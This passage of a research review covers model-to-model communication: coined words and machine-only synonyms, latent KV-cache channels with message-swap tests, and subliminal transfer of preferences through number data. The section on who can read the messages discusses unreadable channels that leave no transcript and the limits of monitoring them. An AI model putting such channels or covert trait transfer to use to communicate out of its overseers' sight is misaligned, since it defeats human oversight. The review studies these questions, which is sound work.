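Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more powerful model, wrote the longer descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word. The descriptions worked well for flattery (100%) but poorly for overuse of the word "like" (32%). Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its description of the "like" habit on Gemma's overuse of the word in its answers, rather than on any explanation Gemma gave.

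The coined word is a vector in Gemma's own space, so another model would need to learn its own vector, perhaps from the same examples. But an ordinary word that Gemma associates with the coined one can transfer. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its coined word for one-sentence answers, the list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the coined word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

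Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because people wouldn't take it as a request to be brief. Their evidence is an informal experiment with one word. It suggests that two models can share an association that people don't have, though Google made both models and they may have learned from similar text. Both models also already had the concept of a short answer, so the experiment doesn't show that one model can use a word to give another a new concept.

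One of their experiments comes closer to that. It taught a model to write answers that are more probable under a stronger Gemini model than a reference answer is. This property depends on another model's internal workings, and no ordinary word names it. The model succeeded in 28% of cases with five examples in the prompt and in 67% with a coined word.

Much of this success may be due to length. When Hewitt and colleagues used their coined word for "short" without asking for probable answers, 72% of the answers counted as probable, more than with the word meant for probable answers. They argue that the model does not simply shorten its answers, since only 4% were short when they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers. But only 24% of those answers counted as probable, so the model may have learned little about probability beyond its link with length.

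How well examples work also depends on the receiver. In a separate test, Hewitt and colleagues defined the simpler concepts by giving ten examples in the prompt, with no training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more powerful than Gemma, did quite well. Gemma did much worse than it had with trained words, even though the concepts were as simple as flattery and brevity.

### Written lessons from one model to another

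Language models can also leave each other notes in plain English. In *Forage V2*, Xie (2026) tested this with agents that collect data and must decide for themselves when a collection is complete. In the main experiment, the stronger model, Opus, compiled a list of NVIDIA's desktop graphics processors in six successive runs. The agents wrote down what they had learned after each run, accumulating 54 entries. The weaker model, Sonnet, then did the same task with or without these notes.

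| | Sonnet without notes | Sonnet with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of products found | 93.1% | 98.6% |
| Average number of rounds | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Cost | $9.40 | $5.13 |

The notes reduced the gap in coverage between the two models from 6.6 to 1.1 percentage points. Many of them give facts rather than explanations, for example that a certain website blocks automated access or that the columns of Wikipedia's tables vary between product series. A few come closer to conveying a concept, because they state which variants count as products for this task. Sonnet could follow all of these without learning a new concept.

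The coverage figures also need some caution, because the system measures coverage against one agent's estimate of how many products exist. Three runs with notes arrived at exactly 266 products, which Xie takes as a sign that the notes made the estimates more accurate. The runs might also agree because they all inherited the same definition from Opus, good or bad. A product list checked by someone outside the system would distinguish these explanations. The savings in time and cost do not depend on the estimate in the same way, though an agent that adopts a narrower definition will also finish sooner.

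A stronger test would use a category that the weaker model has been shown to lack. It would compare notes explaining that category with notes of the same length about other parts of the task, by testing the model on cases that the notes do not mention.

### What a model can put into words

A sender can only describe a concept if its internal representation of the concept influences what it says. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study mainly of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, tries to separate the representations that a model can report from the rest. Its method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's final layer. For layer ℓ it computes

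J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last one. The average E covers a thousand texts and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that the model uses to choose its output gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the vector for "lightning" to the activations makes the model more disposed to say "lightning" when an occasion arises, though not necessarily at once.

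*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space as everything that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can add up to. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside this space, which typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder outside it.

To see which part the model uses when it reports a concept, they asked it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice, say soccer, with that of another item, such as rugby. They counted the replacement as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

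| What they exchanged | Success |
|---|---|
| The vectors from the Jacobian lens | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

They had scaled all the changes to the same size, so the small part inside the J-space was not at a disadvantage. When they also stopped the part outside from influencing the J-space in later layers, that part's effect fell to zero.

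A model can use information that it isn't ready to report. In one test, Claude read a passage about past events and had to predict the next word. It chose a word that fitted the past tense, but "past" was not among the top words that the lens found while Claude was reading. When the researchers instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. This is encouraging for explanation, because the right question made the property reportable. But a sender may not mention a distinction it relies on unless the receiver asks about it.

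Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that when researchers blocked the model's J-space, it still wrote fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. Much of what a model does well may therefore depend on representations it could not describe. A receiver might still learn some of this from examples, since the sender only has to produce or sort cases, as AlphaZero did without words.

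We should not conclude that 93% of a concept is impossible to put into words, because variance measures the size of a part of the representation, not how much of the concept's meaning that part carries. The basic form of the lens also covers only words that are single tokens, so it can miss something the model could express in a phrase. This matters most for concepts without a name, which are the ones a sender would most need to explain. For those, we cannot tell from the lens whether the sender has no way to describe the concept or only lacks a single word for it.

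## Passing internal states directly from one model to another

When one model sends another a message in text, it has to turn its internal states into words, one token at a time, and the receiver has to build its own states from those words. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, give three reasons to skip this step: text carries less information than the states behind it, words are ambiguous, and generating text takes time. In their example, a coding model sends a writing model an instruction about where to insert some content. The coding model treats a certain symbol as the break between paragraphs, but the instruction doesn't convey this, so the writing model puts the content in the wrong place.

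Two copies of one model can exchange internal states directly, but states passed between two separately trained models must be converted first because the models don't share a coordinate system. The direction that represents "fruit" in one may represent something else, or nothing, in the other.

### Anchors that both models know

Moschella and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022). They choose a set of anchors, which are items that both models have processed, and describe every other item by how similar it is to each anchor:

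r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)).

Here x is the item's vector, a₁ to aₖ are the anchors' vectors, and cos is cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions. In the table below, model B's space is model A's space rotated 90° anticlockwise.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plum (anchor) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Carrot (anchor) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Beetroot | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
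| Beetroot's similarity to plum | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Beetroot's similarity to carrot | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If A sent B its raw vector for beetroot, (0.6, 0.8), B would compute a similarity of 0.8 to plum and −0.6 to carrot, and would classify beetroot as a kind of fruit. But the relative description, (0.6, 0.8), is the same in both models. A network trained on relative descriptions from A can therefore use those from B without further training, whereas stitching needs a new layer for each pair of models.

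The method depends on the two spaces having the same shape. If B also stretched its plum direction to twice the length, beetroot's similarities in B would be about 0.83 to plum and 0.55 to carrot, reversing their order. Real models often agree on neighbours but not on distances, so some distortion of this kind is likely.

The choice of anchors also limits which concepts can be transferred. Suppose A has a third dimension for how poisonous something is, and the anchors plum and carrot are both at zero on it. A deadly mushroom at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and an edible one at (0.6, 0, −0.8) then have the same description, (0.6, 0), so the distinction disappears. A concept that only the sender uses is especially likely to be lost this way when the anchors are familiar ones.

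Later work needed no matched anchors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates text embeddings between models. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. The system learns from one collection of embeddings from each model, with no passage known to be in both. Training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real embeddings of the target model, that return to the original embedding when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between passages. For the best pairs of models, translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, and vec2vec matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without an error.

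This can work only if the cloud of embeddings is asymmetric enough to show which parts correspond. A noughts and crosses board looks the same after a quarter turn, so the corners of two boards can't be matched from their lines alone. The success of vec2vec suggests that the embeddings of large text collections have few such symmetries, at least for models trained on similar text.

### Cache-to-Cache step by step

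A language model stores much more about a text than a single vector. For every token it has read, it keeps a key and a value at each layer, which together make up the KV cache. To write the next token, it compares a query with all the keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. If engineers add another model's keys and values to the cache in a suitable form, the receiving model uses them as it uses its own.

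In Fu and colleagues' system, both models first read the same input. Since they may split it into different tokens, the system converts each of the receiver's tokens to text and splits that text with the sender's tokenizer. If this produces several tokens, the system keeps the one that covers the most text. It then pairs the two models' last layers, then their second-to-last layers, and so on until the shallower model has no layers left.

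A small network called the fuser combines each pair of layers. In simplified form, it computes

new cache = Cₙ + gₙ · Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₘ),

where Cₙ is the receiver's own cache at layer n and Sₘ is the sender's cache at the matching layer. Fₙ joins the two, projects them into the receiver's format and adjusts the weight of each part to suit the input. The gate gₙ is either 0 or 1 once training is over, so the fuser can leave a layer alone where outside information would do harm. Because the result is added to Cₙ, the receiver keeps its own reading of the text.

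Fu and colleagues left both language models unchanged and trained only the fuser. They trained it on 500,000 examples of ordinary instruction data to improve the receiver's predictions of the next token.

The system's average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was 6.4 to 14.2 percentage points higher than that of single models and about 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than that of models exchanging text messages. It was also 2.5 times as fast as exchanging text, on average. One sender, a base model that had never been trained to follow instructions, answered at most 6% of the questions correctly by itself, mostly because it ignored the instructions. Its cache still raised the receiver's average accuracy from 37.0% to 48.8%, so a model that answers poorly can still have internal states that help another model.

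Before building the fuser, Fu and colleagues trained a small network to turn the cache of Qwen3-4B into that of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In a two-dimensional plot, the translated caches filled only part of the region occupied by the receiver's own caches. The researchers conclude that the larger model's information doesn't fully cover the smaller one's. Such plots distort areas, so this would be weak evidence alone, but a later test supports the conclusion. When the translated cache replaced the receiver's cache instead of adding to it, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

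A further control raises the question of how much the sender contributes. The receiver in every row below is Qwen3-0.6B.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver fine-tuned, with no sender | 41.5% |
| Fuser, with a second copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4% |
| Fuser, with Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 48.0% |

Most of the 11-point gain remains when the sender has no knowledge that the receiver lacks. The last step accounts for only 1.5 points. Fu and colleagues take it as a sign that a different model adds understanding that the receiver lacks, and they may well be right.

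### Whether the receiver also reads the source

The receiver in those experiments read every question itself, so it could do well even if the cache contained no information about the question. In a harder test, the receiver doesn't see the source and can get its content only through the channel. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *See What I See, Know What I Think* and found that the two require very different things of a message.

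In the first experiment, one copy of Qwen3-4B passed its cache to another after some of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values had been set to zero. When the receiver could read the question, keeping ten groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for all 288. Ten groups picked at random did equally well. When the receiver couldn't read the question, accuracy stayed low with up to 150 groups, then reached 83.4% with 250 and 88.0% with all 288.

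Their translation map is therefore meant to preserve the whole cache. Keys also encode each token's position in the text, in a form that differs between models, so the system removes the sender's position code, translates the content and adds the receiver's code. In training, the map first learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have computed from the same text. It then learns to help the receiver produce good answers, and in half of these later training examples the receiver doesn't see the question.

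Chen and colleagues tried all six ordered pairs of three Qwen3 models and one pair from different families, Mistral and Qwen. These results are from the harder test, in which only the sender saw the question.

| Sender and receiver | Channel | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Science (ARC-Challenge) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | Their translated cache | 91.4% | 93.6% | 64.6% |
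| | Text | 28.0% | 23.7% | 22.9% |
| | Cache-to-Cache | 0.4% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B | Their translated cache | 65.0% | 77.1% | 41.0% |
| | Text | 62.2% | 75.4% | 51.8% |
| | Cache-to-Cache | 2.7% | 31.9% | 25.6% |

The low figures for Cache-to-Cache are unsurprising, since its design assumes that both models read the same input. The low figures for text between the Qwen models may have arisen because the sender left out something the receiver needed, such as the lettered options, rather than because of a limit of language. A multiple-choice question can simply be copied into a message, and Mistral's messages worked much better. The results suggest that the translated cache carried the question reliably between models in the same family, and that across families it did slightly better than text on subjects in its training and worse on medicine, which was not among them.

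In another experiment, two senders each read one document before any question was asked, and a receiver later had to combine information from both. With Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen3-4B as receiver, the receiver gave exactly the correct answer 56.0% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a receiver that read all the documents itself. The map had been trained on about 20,000 questions of this type, while the receiver working alone had no such training, so the higher score doesn't show that the states contained more information than the documents.

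Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, tested a case between these two extremes, in which both models saw the question but each had only part of the evidence. Their system, XKV, compresses both models' caches into a small joint memory, from which each position in the receiver's cache retrieves its own update. The information passed to the receiver therefore depends on what it has already read. However, when they built the memory from the sender's cache alone, the score dropped by only about half a point.

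The experiments covered every ordered pair of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives average scores over five sets of questions, first for XKV and then for text.

| Receiver | Qwen as sender | Gemma as sender | Llama as sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51.2 / 45.4 | 51.3 / 45.9 | 52.9 / 49.3 |
| Gemma | 43.0 / 43.0 | 43.2 / 40.4 | 43.0 / 44.3 |
| Llama | 62.7 / 56.3 | 62.2 / 55.8 | 62.0 / 59.4 |

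XKV was better than text on average and 6.8 times as fast, but its scores hardly depend on the sender. Changing the sender changes XKV's score in any row by less than two points, while text scores rise by up to four points when the largest model, Llama, writes the message. Perhaps XKV can use all three senders' internal states equally well, since the evidence consists of short passages that any of them can encode. Or perhaps much of the gain comes from what the translator learned in training, and would remain if the sender contributed little. Swapping the messages could distinguish these two explanations, which the reported scores can't do.

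Most of these systems need a new translator for each ordered pair of models, which means 90 for a group of ten. *Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by returning to shared anchors. Each model gets one encoder and one decoder, connected to a common space by simple maps fitted on texts that all the models have read. The receiver is a model that handles images, and the message enters through its image input slots because it has already learned to read continuous vectors there.

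With models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, SmolVLM and LFM), accuracy averaged 6.0 points higher than with text. The agents worked together as planner, critic, refiner and judge, each with its own task prompt, so this result belongs with the easier test. Training on less data gave mixed results. One team of agents improved on all nine benchmarks, while another did worse than with text on six.

### Swapping the messages

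If a message helps because of its content, a message about a different question should not help. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) applied this check to three published systems. They replaced the cache with one from another question, with zeros, or with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and changed nothing else.

In the first test, the sender read four lines that assigned invented words to invented names, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", so the receiver could not work out the pairings on its own. The receiver then had to pick which of the four names went with a given word, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. When the same lines were in the receiver's own prompt, it was right almost every time.

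| System | What it passes | Correct cache | Cache from another question | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The whole cache, between copies of Qwen3-8B | 100% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| KVComm | 11 of 36 layers, in Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| Cache-to-Cache | A translated cache, from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23.0% | 22.7% | 6.0% |

LatentMAS passes this test completely. With the wrong cache it scored below chance, because the receiver relied on that cache, and about 64% of its answers were correct for the question the cache came from. KVComm transmitted a little information, and Cache-to-Cache transmitted none that the test could detect, although its cache still scored much better than a cache of zeros. Cheng and colleagues tested one released version of each system and don't claim that the published gains are false. Their Cache-to-Cache result agrees with Chen and colleagues,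 who found that the method failed when the receiver couldn't see the question.

They then repeated the swap for LatentMAS on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver reads the question and can solve it alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with both the correct cache and one from another question. On medical questions the scores were 75.2% and 74.8%, while a cache of zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points. The receiver needed a well-formed cache at that point, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. A comparison with zeros alone would have wrongly suggested that the message was valuable.

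Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, examined the same system on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and found a more even split. For Qwen3-4B, messages raised accuracy by 15 points. Messages about other problems raised it by 8.3 points, so the remaining 6.7 came from content specific to the problem. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was 10 points, of which only 1.9 depended on the content. These estimates are rough because the tests used 60 and 40 problems. They also compared the sender's message with one the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the smaller model did no better with the sender's message than with its own, so even useful content need not come from another agent.

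If two multiple-choice questions have the same answer letter, a message swapped from one to the other may still point to the right option. In one of its tests, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore swaps messages only between questions with different answers. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) adds a control that rotates the real message at random, which keeps its overall size and spread but scrambles its directions. In a related check, *Vision Wormhole* mismatched the anchor texts, and the receiver reconstructed messages less accurately. This result supports the alignment but doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy depends on it.

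*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) connects a language model to a chess engine and finds that message content clearly matters. The language model receives the engine's states as 32 vectors, along with a short verbal report. The researchers retrained the system with some of the vectors replaced by vectors from other examples. The more vectors they replaced, the closer performance fell to that of a system given only the verbal report. The system did almost as well with the vectors alone as with both the vectors and the report. A chess engine can't write an explanation, so a direct channel is more useful for it than for a language model, which could write its message down.

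### One case or a concept

Sending the list of invented names is clearly informing rather than explaining. The receiver already had the concepts of a name and a word, and the message supplied the pairings. The other tests are similar. Each question comes with its own message, and the receiver itself doesn't change, so once the cache is gone, it can do no more than before.

States can nevertheless carry more than the facts of a case. In a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues let a model read several worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the part of the cache that belonged to the examples. Accuracy was 58.4% without examples, 63.4% with them and 62.3% when only their effect on the question's part of the cache remained. Most of the benefit was therefore preserved in how the examples had changed the model's representation of the question. The experiment used only one model's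 own states, but a sender could in principle pass on the effect of a lesson in the same way.

Researchers could test caches the same way as written lessons, using a category that the receiver doesn't use and cases that the lesson never mentioned. The sender would send the cache from its lesson once, and caches from lessons on other categories would serve as the control. A receiver that passed the test would have the concept for as long as it kept the cache, much as a person can apply a definition while looking at it.

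The way engineers train translation maps may hinder such a transfer. In the first phase used by Chen and colleagues, the ideal translation is what the receiver would have computed by itself. If the sender distinguishes two cases that the receiver treats alike, this phase rewards the map for erasing the difference. The second phase could restore it, but only if the training questions depend on it. Maps fitted on shared anchor texts could also lose the difference, as with the two mushrooms. A map that translates familiar content well may therefore do poorly on the concepts that most need explaining.

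### Who can read the messages

A person can read the text that two agents exchange, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a relayed cache leaves no such transcript. A cache is also far larger than text, with Chen and colleagues estimating about 27 to 30 megabytes per message for their system, against 3 to 4 kilobytes for text. In Qwen3-4B, a 200-token text produces more than 115,000 separate key and value vectors.

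No tool translates such a message completely and reliably into words. The models that learned to describe single activation vectors in English captured only part of what those vectors respond to, and a cache contains many vectors that work together. The XKV paper leaves the interpretation of its messages to future work.

People can still recover some information from an intercepted cache by giving it to a copy of the receiver and asking questions. In the test with invented names, a receiver of the same model as the sender retrieved the right name from the cache every time, and a monitor could have asked it the same questions. This works for facts that someone thinks to ask about, but it is a poor way to discover something unexpected, and the copy's answers might leave out information that affects its behavior.

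A message that people can't read isn't necessarily private. Fu and colleagues count the lack of readable text as a possible benefit, because agents could cooperate while exposing less of their users' content. But Jha and colleagues warn that someone who obtains only a database of embeddings could use vec2vec to translate them into a familiar model's space and infer sensitive facts about the documents. Partial decoding can be enough to break confidentiality but not enough for oversight, because an attacker may need to know only what a document is about, while a supervisor needs to know that nothing important has been missed.

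The case for direct channels is strongest when time is short, when the sender holds evidence that the receiver lacks, or when the sender has no language. Supporters can also argue that text is an imperfect record too, since a model's written explanation may omit or misstate what influenced its decision. However, text works between any two language models without a trained translator, lets a person notice an error or an improper request before the receiver acts on it, and leaves evidence for anyone who investigates later. It was also just as accurate for content that is easy to write down, such as the list of names.

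A system could send both vectors and words, as the chess system does with its verbal report. But nothing forces the words to match the vectors, so a harmless sentence could accompany vectors with quite different effects. Swapping only the vectors would show whether they influence the result beyond what the words convey. If accuracy stays the same when the vectors come from another question, as it did for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, their content adds no accuracy that would justify giving up a readable record.

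## Traits and skills that pass through training without being explained

A message in words or vectors helps a receiver only as long as the receiver keeps it. Training changes the receiver's weights, so the receiver retains what it learns, and nobody has to put it into a message. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, used as hard or soft labels.

Hard labels are text the teacher has written. Soft labels are the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Suppose that after "The best thing in the basket is the", the teacher gives "plum" a probability of 0.6, "cherry" 0.3 and "carrot" 0.1. A soft label contains all three probabilities, while a hard label is one word drawn according to them, so the student needs many hard labels to learn that "plum" is twice as likely as "cherry".

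Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, combine soft labels with the arrangement that Yu and colleagues studied, in which the student writes and the teacher scores. At each token, training reduces

Σᵥ p_S(v) · log(p_S(v) / p_T(v)),

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token v. The sum is zero when the two agree. A student that gave each of the three words a probability of one third would score about 0.24, mainly because it rates the carrot too highly.

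Neither kind of label includes a reason. Training changes the student's weights to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, and the same changes may affect its answers to questions that were not in the training data.

### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from training data that doesn't mention them, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

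The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but patchier in open ones. It did not occur between models that had started training from different random weights.

### Why a shared start helps

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show the mechanism more clearly in a small image network. It has ten outputs for the ten digits and some spare outputs that depend on the same hidden layers. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits. Nobody trains its spare outputs, but they shift as the hidden layers change. The student then learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, yet it classifies digits much better than chance. In their experiments, this worked only if the student started from the teacher's initial weights.

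A toy network with one hidden unit shows why. The unit multiplies its input, which is 1, by a weight w. The task output is twice the unit's value, and the spare output is b times the unit's value. Training can change only w, which starts at 1 in every model.

| | b | Spare output at the start | w after training | Task output after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained on the task | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
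| Student with the teacher's b | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Student with a different b | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −3 |

Both students learn to produce the teacher's spare output, 1.5. The first student also ends up with the teacher's task output. The second ends up with the opposite task output because its spare output depends on the hidden unit in a different way.

The general argument from Cloud and colleagues works similarly. Write Δ for the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and J for the table that records how strongly each spare output responds to each weight. As long as Δ is small, the teacher's spare outputs differ from those of a student at the shared starting point by JΔ. One training step of size η on this difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this change by Δ shows how far it points in the teacher's direction:

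Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, because a square cannot be negative. The step goes partly in the same direction as that change unless the change has no effect on the spare outputs. If the two models start from different weights, the gap between them also includes the difference between their random starting weights, which is unrelated to what the teacher learned.

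*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the first training step, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the later steps in the digit experiment. Throughout training, the student's updates stayed weakly aligned with the direction that improves digit classification, and this alignment helped cause the transfer.

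Li and colleagues add that the number of spare outputs limits how much the teacher can pass on. They also explain that random noise works better than real images as training input because it activates every dimension of the hidden layers, so more of the teacher's change shows up in the spare outputs.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) takes a similar view of language models. It treats the teacher as a practically random network that turns a preference into a pattern of numbers. On this account, a student can recover the preference from those numbers only if it has the same internal structure as the teacher, so the two must share a starting point.

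### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested that requirement in October 2026, mostly with Pythia, a family of small open language models. Three of the published versions were supposed to have different starting weights, but the researchers found that their weights were the same as the original's after the first training step, so they trained new versions themselves.

Each teacher was fine-tuned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, and then wrote numbers. Control students learned from numbers written by the same base model without the preference. In the table, a student counts as a success only if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models did.

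| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, 160 million and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
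| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer without a shared start occurs but is usually weak. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely produce more than 586. The figure of 0.8 points covers only those 5,010 students, so the typical effect is smaller still. The effect also depends on the animal. For dogs, the median was 5.6 points, compared with 49.0 within the same model.

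These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies only to models with the same starting weights. They do show that transfer does not require a shared start. Among OLMo models trained on different data, transfer was not detectably stronger between those that shared starting weights than between those that did not.

Part of the signal lies in how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These lists preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer between copies of a model in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The Pythia result is less surprising given that the teachers in this comparison wrote little more than one number per answer on average, so there was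 hardly any order to lose.

The same-model advantage disappeared when students learned from soft labels. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on invented documents to give them a preference for bears, then had them score text that had been filtered to remove mentions of animals. The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairs of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and a pair of Qwen models. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

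But even when the text never mentions bears, a soft label includes the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position. Tang and colleagues removed 43 tokens for animal names in a version of the training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not vanish. In a similar test from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, transfer almost disappeared, so for that pair the preference had passed mostly through words that both models have in their vocabularies.

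### Good teachers and good students

A teacher model can pass on a liking for dogs only if that liking affects the numbers it generates, and a student model can acquire it only if training on those numbers changes what the student says about dogs. A model that is good at passing on preferences is not necessarily good at acquiring them.

Tang and colleagues separated the two abilities by saving Pythia at 13 points in its original training and using each version to teach every other. They found that transfer is close to a product,

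transfer from t to s ≈ a_t · b_s,

where a_t describes how well version t teaches and b_s how well version s learns. This explained 85 to 97% of the variation, and a correction for versions close together in training raised it to 95 to 98%.

Transfer is the teacher's teaching factor multiplied by the learner's learning factor. Suppose model P has a teaching factor of 0.8 and a learning factor of 0.2, while model Q has 0.6 and 0.9. P then transfers 0.72 to Q but receives only 0.12 from it. P transfers just 0.16 to a copy of itself, so an engineer who tested P only on its own copies would badly underestimate its effect on Q.

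Real models show the same pattern. In the soft-label experiments, Pythia could pass on a preference after about 2,000 training steps but could not acquire one until about 4,000. The finished 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A similarity score that is the same in both directions, such as CKA, could not predict this asymmetry.

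Which model teaches better can also depend on the preference and on how long the student trains. In one pair of Pythia models, the better teacher changed partway through training.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a model's weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices,

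W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where α sets the size of the addition and r is its rank. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. They gave a Qwen teacher a preference for wolves and varied the student's rank. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, subliminal learning disappeared. They suggested that a student could memorise which numbers the teacher tends to write, but at some ranks it reproduces those numbers by adopting the preference instead.

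They also found that the effect depended on the student's standing instructions. When the student had trained with Qwen's default instructions, removing them from the test reduced the 50.4% to 12.9%.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) likewise saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Plain gradient descent had produced no transfer, so they concluded that transfer also needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

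Tang and colleagues then obtained transfer in the 160-million-parameter Pythia by combining full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, so transfer requires neither LoRA nor Adam. But the transfer was weaker than with LoRA, and the students became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, a variant of Adam, produced no transfer at any of the eight learning rates tested. With LoRA, plain gradient descent worked at least as well as AdamW, but its best learning rate was several hundred times larger, so earlier failures with plain gradient descent may have come from steps that were too small.

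*Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data* (Feng, 2026) reports transfer under full fine-tuning too, though it took far more than the usual 10,000 examples. The digit experiment, which used no low-rank addition, also counts against the claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, although LoRA evidently makes it much easier to produce. The finding about instructions still holds, so a student can have a preference that a test with different instructions would miss.

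### What the student acquires

A student doesn't always end up with the trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities to prefer and measured how training changed the student's probability for all 30. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 such tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56.4% at least one of those traits came from the same group, such as a similar hue. The transfer was imprecise even though every student started from the same model as its teacher.

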